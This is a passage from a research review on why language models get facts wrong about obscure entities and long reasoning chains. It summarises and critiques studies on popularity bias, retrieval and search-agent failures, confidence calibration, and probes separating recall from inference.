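Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, had three language models write about 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. They ranked the entities of each kind by page views and divided the ranking into a head, torso and tail, each with a third of the total views. This makes the head very small, with just 81 of about 41,000 rivers. The Rio Grande is in the head, Michigan's Grand River is in the torso, and Connecticut's Pequonnock River is in the tail.

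To score an answer, a small Llama model split it into separate claims, usually 25 to 30 of them, and checked each one against the entity's Wikipedia page. The factuality score is the share of claims that the page supported:

| Model and subject | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, rivers | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5, disasters | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5, cars | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
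| Llama 3 8B, rivers | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B, disasters | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 8B, cars | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

GPT-5 scored 14 to 25 points lower on rare entities than on common ones. Most of the claims are simple statements about one entity, so the need to combine facts explains little of this drop.

Some unsupported claims are true, though. GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard brought heavy rainfall, which the storm's own page did not support but other Wikipedia pages did. Rare entities tend to have short pages, so the method probably marks more true claims about them as unsupported.

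When the researchers added Wikipedia search results to the evidence, GPT-5's gap between head and tail shrank to 8–14 points, mostly because the head scores fell by 8 to 12 points. The tail scores changed by at most 4 points. The checker uses only the five paragraphs that best match each claim, so the search results may have displaced useful paragraphs from the main page. It is therefore unclear whether the smaller gap is more accurate.

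Braslavski and colleagues also checked one fact, the length of each river, directly against Wikidata. GPT-5's typical error was 51 km for head rivers and 99 km for tail rivers, even though tail rivers are generally shorter. Its average percentage error was 10% in the head, 4% in the torso and 17% in the tail. Errors in Wikidata may explain some of this unevenness. At the time, it listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, while Wikipedia listed it as 156.

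### Stored facts that are hard to recall

A model may fail on a rare fact because it never stored the fact or because it can't retrieve it. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored nearly all of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In the leading models, the share of facts stored differed by only a few percentage points between popular and rare facts, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25%.

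They suggest that models recall a fact best when the question resembles the text from which they learned it. This would put rare facts at a disadvantage. Many texts state, in various wordings, that Spielberg directed *Jaws*, so a question about it is likely to resemble at least one of them. A fact about an obscure director may appear in only one or two wordings. Written reasoning helped most on difficult questions, such as those about rare facts, which fits the idea that the models had stored those facts.

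All of these facts come from Wikipedia, which companies are likely to include in their training text. A model may be more likely to lack a fact entirely if it appears only in a local newspaper or parish register.

A model can also describe an entity correctly in general terms and still get the details wrong. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) drew entities at random from Wikidata and asked models for a short overview of each that included three specific facts, such as an actor's occupation, place of birth and children. When GPT-5 attempted an answer, its overview matched the entity 92% of the time, but it got 24% of the requested facts in those matching overviews wrong or left them out. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters matched the entity in only 45% of their attempts, and missed about half the facts when they did. So a good general description of an obscure subject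 is only weak evidence that the details are right.

### The same reasoning about famous and obscure subjects

Questions about obscure entities can differ from questions about famous ones in ways other than popularity. To isolate the effect of popularity, *CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) kept the reasoning pattern the same and changed only the entities.

The researchers started with general rules, such as "a person doesn't need a visa to attend an event if the host country exempts short visits by that person's fellow citizens." They turned the rules into question templates and filled these with entities from Wikidata to produce 15,000 questions. One question is why the politician Katarina Barley would not need a visa to attend the 2024 Champions League final. The final was in London, and Barley is both a German and a British citizen, so there is more than one right answer.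 GPT-4o judged whether each response matched an accepted answer.

Toroghi and colleagues then split the questions into two equal groups by how many facts Wikidata has about the entities. Both groups use the same rules.

| Model | Head half | Tail half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 68.5% | 67.9% | 0.6 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 57.1% | 3.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 43.8% | 2.4 points |
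| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4% | 39.2% | 4.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.6% | 40.9% | 0.7 points |

All five models did slightly worse on the tail half. With about 7,500 questions in each half, chance could produce a difference of up to about 1.5 points, so o3 and DeepSeek show no clear effect. Even on the head half, the best model failed almost a third of the questions. Most failures must therefore have causes other than obscurity, such as errors in reasoning or reasonable answers missing from the accepted list.

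These differences are much smaller than the 14 to 25 points that GPT-5 lost on rivers, disasters and cars. One likely reason is that the two studies define the head differently. A head that contains half of all questions includes many entities only moderately well known, whereas the 81 head rivers are the most famous 0.2%.

The questions also contain strong hints about their answers. One asks why An Chang-ok could not have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. An accepted answer is that An is not a South Korean citizen, which a model could guess without knowing who An is. Toroghi and colleagues found that even answers judged correct often contained false details, especially when the entities were obscure, so a model can apparently give a good reason while inventing facts about the person.

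CommonWhy is the clearest test here of how entity popularity affects reliability when the reasoning stays the same. But its questions are easy to guess, so it probably understates how much popularity affects recall. It also doesn't vary the number of hops, so it can't show on its own whether popularity or hop count matters more.

### When a famous name is the wrong answer

Models may also choose a famous wrong name over an obscure correct one. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, call this popularity bias. In one of their multiple-choice questions, the right answer was Marie de' Medici, a queen of France. The model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois, whose popularity score, based on Wikipedia page views, was nearly three times as high.

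The researchers wrote several versions of each question, with the same right answer but different wrong ones. In one version all three wrong options were less famous than the right answer, in another they were chosen at random, and in a third they were all more famous. On multi-hop questions, the accuracies were:

| Model | Less famous wrong options | Random wrong options | More famous wrong options |
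|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.3% | 65.1% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 44.9% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8% | 41.0% | 42.0% |

Claude and Gemini did about 9 points worse when the wrong options were more famous than the right answer, compared with when they were less famous. The two small models did no worse. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous names are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question.

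The changes in accuracy show a clear effect only in the larger models. The paper nevertheless concludes that the bias affects every model tested, partly because nearly all the errors in the third version were choices of a more famous name. This is weaker evidence than the changes in accuracy, because every wrong option in that version is more famous than the right one, so almost any error would fit the pattern.

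In another version, the right answer was "None of the above", and the wrong options were one famous name and two obscure ones. The models chose the famous name 34% of the time and the right answer 11% of the time. The remaining 55% went to the two obscure names, an average of about 27% each, so the famous name had a moderate advantage.

If models have the same preference when they answer freely, it could also affect the intermediate steps of a chain of inference. A model might replace an obscure bridge entity with a better-known relative or colleague, and then recall an accurate fact about the wrong person.

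When a small model is confidently wrong about a rare entity, the right answer is often not even among its next few choices. A model writes each token by ranking every token in its vocabulary by probability. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, took 500 wrong answers from each of two models, all with a probability of at least 95%, and looked up the rank of the right answer's first token. They used PopQA for rare facts and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, for common ones:

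| Model | Median rank, PopQA | Median rank, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 5 |

In Mistral, the right answer ranked below 100th for 35% of the PopQA errors, compared with 8% of the TriviaQA errors. The comparison is rough, because the two sets contain different kinds of questions and PopQA also includes some famous entities. But it suggests taking the model's second choice would rarely correct a mistake about a rare entity.

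Asking again does not help much either. Huang and colleagues had Mistral retry questions it had answered wrongly from both sets, with some randomness in its choice of words. It repeated its wrong answer 68% of the time and gave the right one 7% of the time. Both models are small, and Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that larger ones recover more rare facts when they reason in writing.

### Looking up rare entities

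Searching documents can supply facts that a model cannot recall, but search systems also do worse on rare entities. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about pictures by retrieving text from Wikipedia and Wikidata. The system answered 74% of questions correctly when the entity's page had more than 10,000 views a month, and 41% when it had fewer than 100. A rival system had almost the same gap.

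In an analysis of 1,200 of the failures, the collection had no entry for the entity in 26% of cases, and in another 12% it had one but the system did not find it. Multi-hop reasoning accounted for 15%. So on this test, missing and unfound entities caused about two and a half times as many failures as multi-hop reasoning, although the proportions would change with the mix of questions.

Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, studied entities that retrieval systems miss even though the collection contains them. These systems, called retrievers, usually convert each text into a list of numbers and return the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. The researchers placed each target entity among 799 unrelated ones and searched for it using the description of a related entity, such as Romanesque architecture for a church in that style. Contriever, an established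 retriever, ranked the target in its top 50 only about 11% of the time, compared with 6% for random ordering.

Real questions usually contain more clues than these searches did, so 11% is not a typical success rate. Taghavi and colleagues used the numbers a retriever assigned to entities to partly predict which ones it would miss. Those numbers don't measure popularity, so some rare entities may be easy to find and some famous ones hard to find.

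### Comparing popularity with hop count

An illustrative calculation shows how a shorter chain can be the riskier one. Suppose a model has a 55% chance of knowing where an obscure person was born. Suppose also that it has a 97% chance of knowing each of the two facts in a question about famous people, and a composition rate of 90%. All of these numbers are invented, as are those for the other questions in the table, and the calculation ignores lucky guesses:

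| Question | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One hop, obscure person | 0.55 | 55% |
| Two hops, famous people | 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.90 | 85% |
| Two hops, famous people, lower composition rate | 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.50 | 47% |
| Two hops, obscure bridge entity | 0.90 × 0.55 × 0.90 | 45% |

The one-hop answer is wrong 45% of the time and the two-hop answer about famous people 15% of the time, so the shorter chain has three times the error rate. The two-hop answer is more likely to be right as long as the composition rate is above 0.55 / (0.97 × 0.97), or about 58%.

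Whether a real model clears that threshold depends largely on whether it writes out its reasoning. With written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 did only about three points worse on Greenblatt's multi-hop questions than on the single facts, a much smaller drop than GPT-5's from head to tail entities. Without written reasoning, the three large models that Detkov and colleagues tested had composition rates of 37% to 64% on two-hop questions, so most of them would do better on the obscure one-hop question in this example. These results come from different models and tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an entity's popularity matters more than an extra hop when a model reasons in writing, and that the extra hop can matter more when the model answers immediately.

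Even without written reasoning, familiarity can matter nearly as much as a hop, as it did for Claude Opus 4 on Greenblatt's questions.

A rare bridge entity combines the two risks, and the question may not show that one is involved. "Where was Albert Einstein's mother born?" mentions only Einstein, who is very famous, but to answer it, a model has to identify Pauline Koch and then recall that she was born in Cannstatt, now part of Stuttgart. In the last row of the table, the model has a 90% chance of knowing the mother's name and, if it does, a 55% chance of knowing her birthplace. With a composition rate of 90%, it answers correctly 45% of the time.

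The composition rate may also be lower for such a person, because the model probably got little practice during training at recalling facts about her from a description. If the rate were 50%, accuracy would fall to about 25%. A reader who judged the risk by Einstein's fame would badly underestimate it, and might not learn that the answer depended on an obscure person unless the model named her.

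## Chains that run through documents and tools

Models do worse on long chains than on short ones even when they can search for facts instead of having to remember them all. Search does raise their accuracy a great deal.

*FinHopper* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 finance questions of one to six hops. A question might require identifying the liquor company with the highest revenue in a certain quarter, then the date of an event at that company, then a market figure for that date. Without search, no model scored more than about 8%, so the models could recall very few of the answers. With public search engines, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67%, the best result in a group of mostly 2025 models. Finance experts using the same search engines scored 82%.

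| Hops | Questions | Experts | Experts, predicted by p^k | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 94% | | 81% |
| 2 | 50 | 90% | 88% | 73% |
| 3 | 39 | 85% | 83% | 70% |
| 4 | 21 | 73% | 78% | 64% |
| 5 | 19 | 66% | 73% | 54% |
| 6 | 21 | 64% | 69% | 31% |

In these scores, a wrong final answer can earn up to half a point for correct intermediate answers. This partial credit mostly raises scores on longer chains, so the share of fully correct answers probably falls faster than the scores in the table.

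The experts' scores fell too, by roughly as much as p^k predicts from their 94% on single hops. So part of the decline would affect anyone who has a small chance of error at each look-up. Claude's scores stayed above its p^k prediction, which is 36% at five hops, but partial credit may explain some of the difference. Between five and six hops, Claude's score fell 23 points, while the experts' fell 2. There were only about 20 questions at each of those lengths, so the size of Claude's drop is uncertain.

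### A data room with buried evidence

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models on a "data room", a closed folder of financial documents written for the experiment. Suppose a credit analyst asks whether a fund may buy more of an investment. The model has to find the version of the fund's rules in force on the date of a meeting, the clause that limits any single investment, and the fund's current value in a monthly report. None of these documents refers to the others.

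Sánchez ran one flagship model from each of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Zhipu, Alibaba, Google and Meta) on 41 questions, three times each. In the clean condition, the folder contained only the documents needed for the answer. In the buried condition, it contained the whole data room. In both conditions, the models could search and open files.

| Hops | Questions | Clean: range | Clean: average | Buried: range | Buried: average |
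|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 100% | 100% | 92–100% | 97% |
| 3 | 9 | 85–96% | 92% | 70–89% | 80% |
| 4 | 17 | 76–90% | 84% | 67–75% | 70% |
| 5 | 7 | 55–86% | 66% | 38–71% | 57% |

The models' scores fell by an average of 34 points between two hops and five, even when the folder contained no irrelevant documents. Adding irrelevant documents lowered scores by another 9 points at five hops. Most of the decline therefore occurred even when the models didn't have to pick out the right documents.

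Length may not be the only cause, because the longer questions probably also contain harder steps. One five-hop question appears to require finding every investment issued by one company, removing those the fund has since left, and adding up the rest. All six models answered every two-hop question correctly with clean evidence, so if each hop were equally reliable, they should have made almost no mistakes on five-hop questions.

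The five-hop figures are based on seven questions, so each one counts for 14 points. The hop counts come from how the questions were designed. Sánchez checked that no question states its steps, but did not establish that every hop is necessary.

The automatic grader also rejected some correct answers because it searched for the expected text and missed equivalents, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". When Sánchez accepted such equivalents, 46 of about 1,470 results changed from wrong to right. If answers to longer questions can take more forms, this flaw would exaggerate the decline. Sánchez also found that two of the 41 questions were defective. The harm from burying the evidence was too large to attribute to chance for four of the six models when all 41 questions were included, but for only two models when the defective questions were removed.

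Sánchez also reviewed the grader's decisions and works at Toryx, a company developing more audits of this kind. The paper discloses the grader's problems and does not rank the models.

### Confidence and receipts

Each model also rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. Sánchez reports that models are often highly confident when they are wrong. When the evidence was buried, 72% of the wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or more, and only 9% had a confidence below 50.

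However, the share of confident errors depends on the grader. It fell from 72% to about 50% under a provisional rescoring that accepted more wordings, so many of the apparent errors may have been correct answers that deserved high confidence.

Sánchez also writes that a model states the same confidence whether it is right or wrong, but the results do not bear this out for every model. Combining the six models' answers on buried evidence gives these figures:

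| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | 564 | 85% |
| Below 90 | 159 | 49% |

A stated confidence below 90 was a useful warning sign, but about half of all wrong answers came with a confidence of 90 or more. The sign's usefulness also varied greatly by model. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max was right 93% of the time when its stated confidence was 90 or more and 43% of the time when it was lower. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly every answer a confidence of 90 or more, so its confidence did little to help identify its mistakes.

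Sánchez argues that people who have to sign off on an answer need "receipts" more than confidence scores. A receipt links one claim to the passage that supports it, in a document that someone else can open and check. An ordinary citation may not do this, because a model can cite a real document that does not support what it wrote.

The paper illustrates the risk with an incident from its own preparation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave Sánchez accurate tables of results and, in the same tone, three invented claims about the study, including one about what one of the study's scripts did. One incident is not enough to establish how often this happens, but in this case a receipt for the numbers would not have covered the explanation around them.

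An answer that depends on a chain of steps should show the evidence for each step. In the fund example, a reader could confirm that a clause permits the purchase and still not notice that the clause comes from an outdated version of the rules. Sánchez did not test whether asking models to show this evidence makes them more accurate.

### Distractors that multiply with the hops

A model can also fail when it is given all the documents and doesn't have to search. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) tested this with questions from MuSiQue, an established set of two- to four-hop questions based on Wikipedia. A model can answer some questions from memory, and one of their examples is who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. To prevent this, they used a language model to rewrite the supporting paragraphs with invented names. They also added paragraphs that support false chains,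 which diverge from the correct chain at different hops.

The newest models in the study were Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude 4.5 models, all from 2025. The figures are the share of answers that exactly matched the expected text:

| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 45.1% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.5% | 39.7% | 31.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.2% | 29.9% | 23.7% |

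All three models did worst at four hops, but Yun and colleagues gave each question as many false chains as it had hops. A four-hop question therefore had twice as many false chains as a two-hop question, so the worse performance could come from the extra false chains, the longer reasoning chain, or both.

They did measure the effect of the traps across all lengths together. Gemini scored 59.1% with the original paragraphs, 50.9% with invented names, and 47.7% when the false chains were also added. The traps therefore lowered its score by about 3 points, nearly as much as the 4 points it lost between two hops and four. The 3-point drop is uncertain, because Gemini scored 44.3% in the main results on what should be the same test.

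Scores were low even at two hops, although large models made no mistakes on two-hop chains when Detkov and colleagues stated the facts directly in the prompt. In this test, the models had to extract the facts from paragraphs, and some of those facts contradicted what the models had learned in training. Exact matching also lowers the scores, as it did on Omanic, and automatic rewriting may have spoiled some questions.

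### The weakest link

A model may overlook the right document even when it is in the prompt. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) studied this in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* by moving documents around in the prompt. One of their questions, also from MuSiQue, asks for the county in which the racing driver Lloyd Dane was born. One document describes him as a driver from Eldon, Missouri, and another places Eldon in Miller County. They put these two documents among sixteen irrelevant ones.

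The small model Ministral 8B answered 29.7% of such questions correctly when both documents were in the first third of the prompt, and 18.7% when both were in the middle third. With one document in each of those thirds, it scored 21.5%, closer to the lower figure. The model's accuracy depends largely on the document it is most likely to overlook, which the researchers call the weakest link effect. Within the same third, the distance between the two documents mattered little.

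The effect also appeared in longer chains. Qwen3-8B answered 39.3% of four-hop questions correctly when all four documents were in the first third. Moving one of them to the middle third lowered accuracy to 32.6%, nearly as low as the 30.6% the model scored with all four there.

Zhang and colleagues added a sentence telling the model which two documents contained the answer, to find out how much of the problem came from overlooked evidence. This raised accuracy on the MuSiQue questions by 5 to 11 points when the documents were in the last third. They conclude that models fail mostly because they don't recognise the evidence, and that they can combine it once they recognise it.

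Their results support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 23% with all eighteen documents and 40% with only the two it needed, so 60% of its answers were still marked wrong when it had no other documents to distract it. The researchers estimate that more lenient scoring would raise accuracy on these questions by 8 to 15 points, which still leaves many failures that overlooked documents cannot explain.

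Letting a model reason first helped. In the middle and last thirds, pointing to the right documents raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by more than 8 points without reasoning and by about 5 with it, so the model overlooked some evidence even when it reasoned. All the models in this study had 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the effects may differ in size for the largest models.

### Questions of the same length can differ more than questions of different lengths

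Zhang and colleagues also gave the models nothing but the documents they needed for questions of each length. If extra hops were the main difficulty, accuracy should have fallen steadily:

| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 36% | 33% |
| Ministral 8B | 37% | 26% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42% | 38% | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42% | 34% | 42% |

Only Llama did worse with each added hop. Qwen2.5-14B did better on four-hop questions than on two-hop ones, so other differences between the questions must matter at least as much as the number of hops.

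The way the facts fit together is one such difference. In some questions, each fact leads to the next. In others, two separate lines of inquiry meet in a single step, as when a model has to identify a person and a place independently before it can look up something about both. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, report the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on MuSiQue by length and by shape. The model had the paragraphs in its prompt and wrote out its reasoning. Combining the two sets of results gives approximate figures for each group:

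| Hops | Two lines of inquiry meet | Other shapes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | | 61% |
| 3 | 48% | 57% |
| 4 | 37% | 59% |

Where no such meeting occurs, four-hop questions were about as easy as two-hop questions. Scores on four-hop questions differed by roughly 22 points depending on the shape. The groups may also differ in subject matter, so the shape may not account for the whole gap.

A question that needs a long, branching chain of steps can still be easy. On another set of questions, 2WikiMultiHopQA, the same model got 98% of the four-step comparisons right, which was higher than its score on the shorter chains. A typical comparison is which of two films had the older director. Liu and colleagues attribute the high score to the rigid wording of these questions. Naming both possible answers in the question probably also helps, because a guess is then right half the time.

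The study also tested the skills that a chain requires separately, by asking nine models to plan the steps for each MuSiQue question. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the steps with their answers, it correctly marked which steps depended on which in 98.6% of the questions. When it received only the sub-questions and also had to answer them and name the supporting paragraphs, it got everything right in 49%. The most common failure was a step with both a wrong answer and a wrong paragraph.

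For Claude, then, working out how the steps connect was much easier than getting each step right from the text. Weaker models also struggled to divide up the question. Llama 3.1 70B left out about one step on average when a question needed four. The models wrote these plans on request, and the plans may not match how a model would answer the question.

### Did the search fail, or what came after it?

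When a model has to find the documents itself, each answer can determine what it searches for next. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, use the example question of who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper *The North Star*. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, and one correct answer is Helen Pitts Douglass. A model might instead settle on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and use up its remaining searches on Nell's marriage. The right documents are in the collection, but the model never searches for them. The researchers call this search drift.

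A search system based on GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, got 551 of 1,000 MuSiQue questions wrong. In 382 of those cases, it had never retrieved a document it needed. The share of wrong answers with a missing document rose from 62% on two-hop questions to 81% on four-hop questions.

The researchers then gave the system a checklist of sub-questions to track, without changing the search engine or the documents. Errors with missing evidence fell from 382 to 234, but total errors fell only from 551 to 533, because the system more often gave up or answered wrongly for other reasons.

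Part of that shift comes from how Wei and colleagues classified the errors. If the system with the checklist marked a sub-question as settled before it had found the evidence, they counted this as a reasoning error, even though a document was missing. Reasoning errors rose by about 90, so this rule could account for more than half of the drop in missing evidence. The total number of errors, which does not depend on the classification, barely changed, and this suggests that a better-organised search was not enough for this model.

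Missing evidence accounts for a smaller share of errors in stronger systems. *SearchAuditor* (2026) attributes only 22.8% of failures across eight search agents to evidence the agent never retrieved. The share was 29% to 33% for the agents that searched least and 16% to 19% for those that searched most. More than half of the latter group's failures came from mishandling possible answers they had found or neglecting a condition in the question.

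Models that search more are not necessarily more accurate. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), the most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, answered 74% of questions correctly with a median of 14 searches, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, answered 38% correctly with 33. For every agent, the share of needed evidence it found was 5 to 14 percentage points higher than the share of questions it answered correctly. This gap is only weak evidence that agents have trouble combining facts, because an agent that finds half of the documents needed for each question may be unable to answer any of the questions.

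Models also differ in where they fail. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), which tested models on collections of documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro went to the wrong document in 21% of its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 4%, but in 9% it found the right page and still gave the wrong answer. On multi-hop questions, the number of pages between two pieces of evidence did not affect accuracy, but accuracy was 38 points lower when the evidence came from passages on very different topics, perhaps because the first passage then gives few hints about where to look for the second.

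An invented example shows what look-up can and cannot repair. Suppose a model remembers each fact with probability 0.60, but with documents available it finds and recognises each one with probability 0.95. Suppose also that it combines the facts correctly 90% of the time, whatever the length of the chain:

| | 2 hops | 5 hops |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 0.60² × 0.90 = 32% | 0.60⁵ × 0.90 = 7% |
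| With documents | 0.95² × 0.90 = 81% | 0.95⁵ × 0.90 = 70% |

Look-up makes the model ten times as likely to get the five-hop answer right, because it no longer needs to have learned all five facts. But the error rate with look-up still rises from 19% at two hops to 30% at five. Adding more documents would not lower that rate, because the documents already contain the facts and the remaining errors come from failures to find, recognise or join them.

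## Whether a model can tell recall from inference

A model that answers from a document can cite the passage it used, but when it answers from memory, the reader sees only the claim. "Einstein's mother was born in Cannstatt" looks the same whether the model recalled the whole statement or combined two facts to produce it. Combining facts adds a risk of error, especially when the model doesn't write out its reasoning, so it would help to know which it did.

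That raises three questions. Does the network's internal state differ between recall and inference? Can an outside observer detect the difference, from the internal state or from the model's answers? Can the model report the difference truthfully? A yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the others, because a network can contain information that never appears in its answers.

### A direction that separates two kinds of question

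Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for an internal difference between reasoning and recall in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They put school mathematics problems in a reasoning group and PopQA questions about single facts in a memory group. They also divided the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, using GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning each one needed.

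For each group, the researchers averaged the model's hidden states at the end of the question. Subtracting the memory average from the reasoning average gives a direction in the space of hidden states. A question's position along this direction closely matched GPT-4o's rating, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly. Programming problems, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the middle.

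They then steered the models by adding a multiple of this direction to the hidden states. They pushed reasoning questions further towards the reasoning side and memory questions the other way. Accuracy before and after was:

| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | MMLU-Pro, memory | School mathematics | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24% → 34% | 41% → 48% | 49% → 53% | 33% → 36% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29% → 45% | 38% → 50% | 62% → 64% | 29% → 30% |
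| Mistral 7B | 21% → 22% | 38% → 44% | 35% → 36% | 30% → 31% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11% → 17% | 19% → 25% | 12% → 12% | 19% → 20% |

In one case, Llama had to give the speed of a sound wave after its frequency quadruples. It worked out that the speed would fall to a quarter. When the researchers steered it towards recall, it correctly answered that the speed of sound does not depend on frequency.

Most of the large gains are on the multiple-choice test, while the gains on PopQA are 1 or 2 points. These were base models, not yet trained to follow instructions, so the push may partly have helped them answer in the expected form. The main results also don't compare the gains with those from pushes in random directions.

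A more basic limit is that GPT-4o rated the questions from their text alone, so the correlation shows only that the hidden state reflects what kind of question the model has read. If one model recalled an answer and another inferred it, the question's rating would be the same. The reasoning questions were also mostly about mathematics and science, and Hong and colleagues did not test whether a two-hop question about ordinary facts falls on the reasoning side.

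### Detecting the dataset instead of the reasoning

A probe is a classifier trained to read a model's hidden states, and it will use whatever distinguishes its examples. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) showed that this can be misleading in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They ran Qwen3-14B on 750 questions from three datasets, each meant to test one kind of reasoning: deduction, generalising from examples, or finding the best explanation. At layer 32 of 40, a probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

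But another probe also identified the dataset with 100% accuracy. Each kind of reasoning came from a single dataset, so the two probes had learned the same thing. The researchers then removed everything in the hidden states that they could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. The reasoning probe's accuracy dropped to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

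Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains the whole separation. Their control cannot establish this, because removing everything associated with a dataset also removes everything associated with its kind of reasoning. Accuracy would fall to about chance even if the network did represent the three kinds of reasoning differently. They acknowledge that the procedure may remove a genuine signal, but they do show that the original 100% accuracy was not evidence of one.

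They also tried steering the model towards another kind of reasoning. On up to 15 questions that the model had got wrong, this corrected 40% of the answers, while pushes of the same size in 20 random directions corrected 32% on average. Five of those directions did at least as well as the chosen one. With so few questions, the test can't rule out a modest effect from the chosen direction.

Hong and colleagues also tested steering on 184 questions that Llama had answered wrongly and whose hidden states were on the "wrong" side for their rating. Steering raised accuracy on these from 0% to 21%. But since accuracy started at zero, any disturbance that changed some answers could only raise it, and random pushes corrected an even larger share of Qwen's errors, though on different questions.

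Neither study compares recall with inference from facts. Hong and colleagues partly answer the format objection, because their direction also separates the two halves of MMLU-Pro, where every question has the same format. But the halves still differ in subject and wording. For example, physics problems contain numbers more often than history questions do.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would keep the wording and topic the same and change only whether the model has to recall the answer or infer it. Suppose a model is trained on documents about invented people. One document gives the birthplace of Marcus Halloway's friend without naming the friend. For a second person, one document names the friend and another gives the friend's birthplace. When asked "Where was this person's friend born?", the model can recall the answer for Marcus but has to infer it for the second person.

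The researchers would assign people to the two groups at random, train a probe on some of them and test it on the rest. They would keep only correct answers, so that the probe couldn't succeed by detecting errors. A second probe, using only the text of the question, should do no better than chance. If it did better, something in the questions would be revealing the groups. The researchers would compare any steering with steering along random directions, as Sahoo and colleagues recommend.

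The difficulty is finding a model that can do the inference. Karmim and colleagues' small models almost never combined separate facts about invented people. Llama could sometimes complete chains that lead from an invented person to a real programming language and its creator, so those chains are more promising.

With real facts, researchers rarely know which answers a model could have recalled. *LogitTrace* (2025), which looks for signs that a model has memorised test questions, notes that researchers usually can't check whether a question was in the training data. Some answers also can't be labelled as only recalled or only inferred. In the Dallas trace, for example, Claude reached "Austin" through recall and inference at once.

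When a prompt contains a document the model was also trained on, and the model's memory agrees with the document, the answer is the same whichever the model used. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) proposes comparing the model's hidden states with and without the document. The size of the change indicates whether the model was likely trained on the document, but doesn't by itself establish where a particular claim in the answer came from.

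### Familiar names

Claude 3.5 Haiku has an internal signal related to what it has learned. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replies that it can't find a record of him, but when asked about Michael Jordan, it answers "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues traced both replies and found that "can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question. Jordan's name activates features for known entities, which suppress the "can't answer" features. Batkin's name doesn't activate the known-entity features, so the "can't answer" features stay active and the model declines to answer.

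Interventions support this account. When the researchers activated the known-entity features on the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical". But activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make it refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions had to be strong to have much effect, so other mechanisms are probably involved.

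This signal doesn't always match what Claude knows. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. The known-entity features were weakly active, apparently because Claude recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. Without any intervention, Claude had declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

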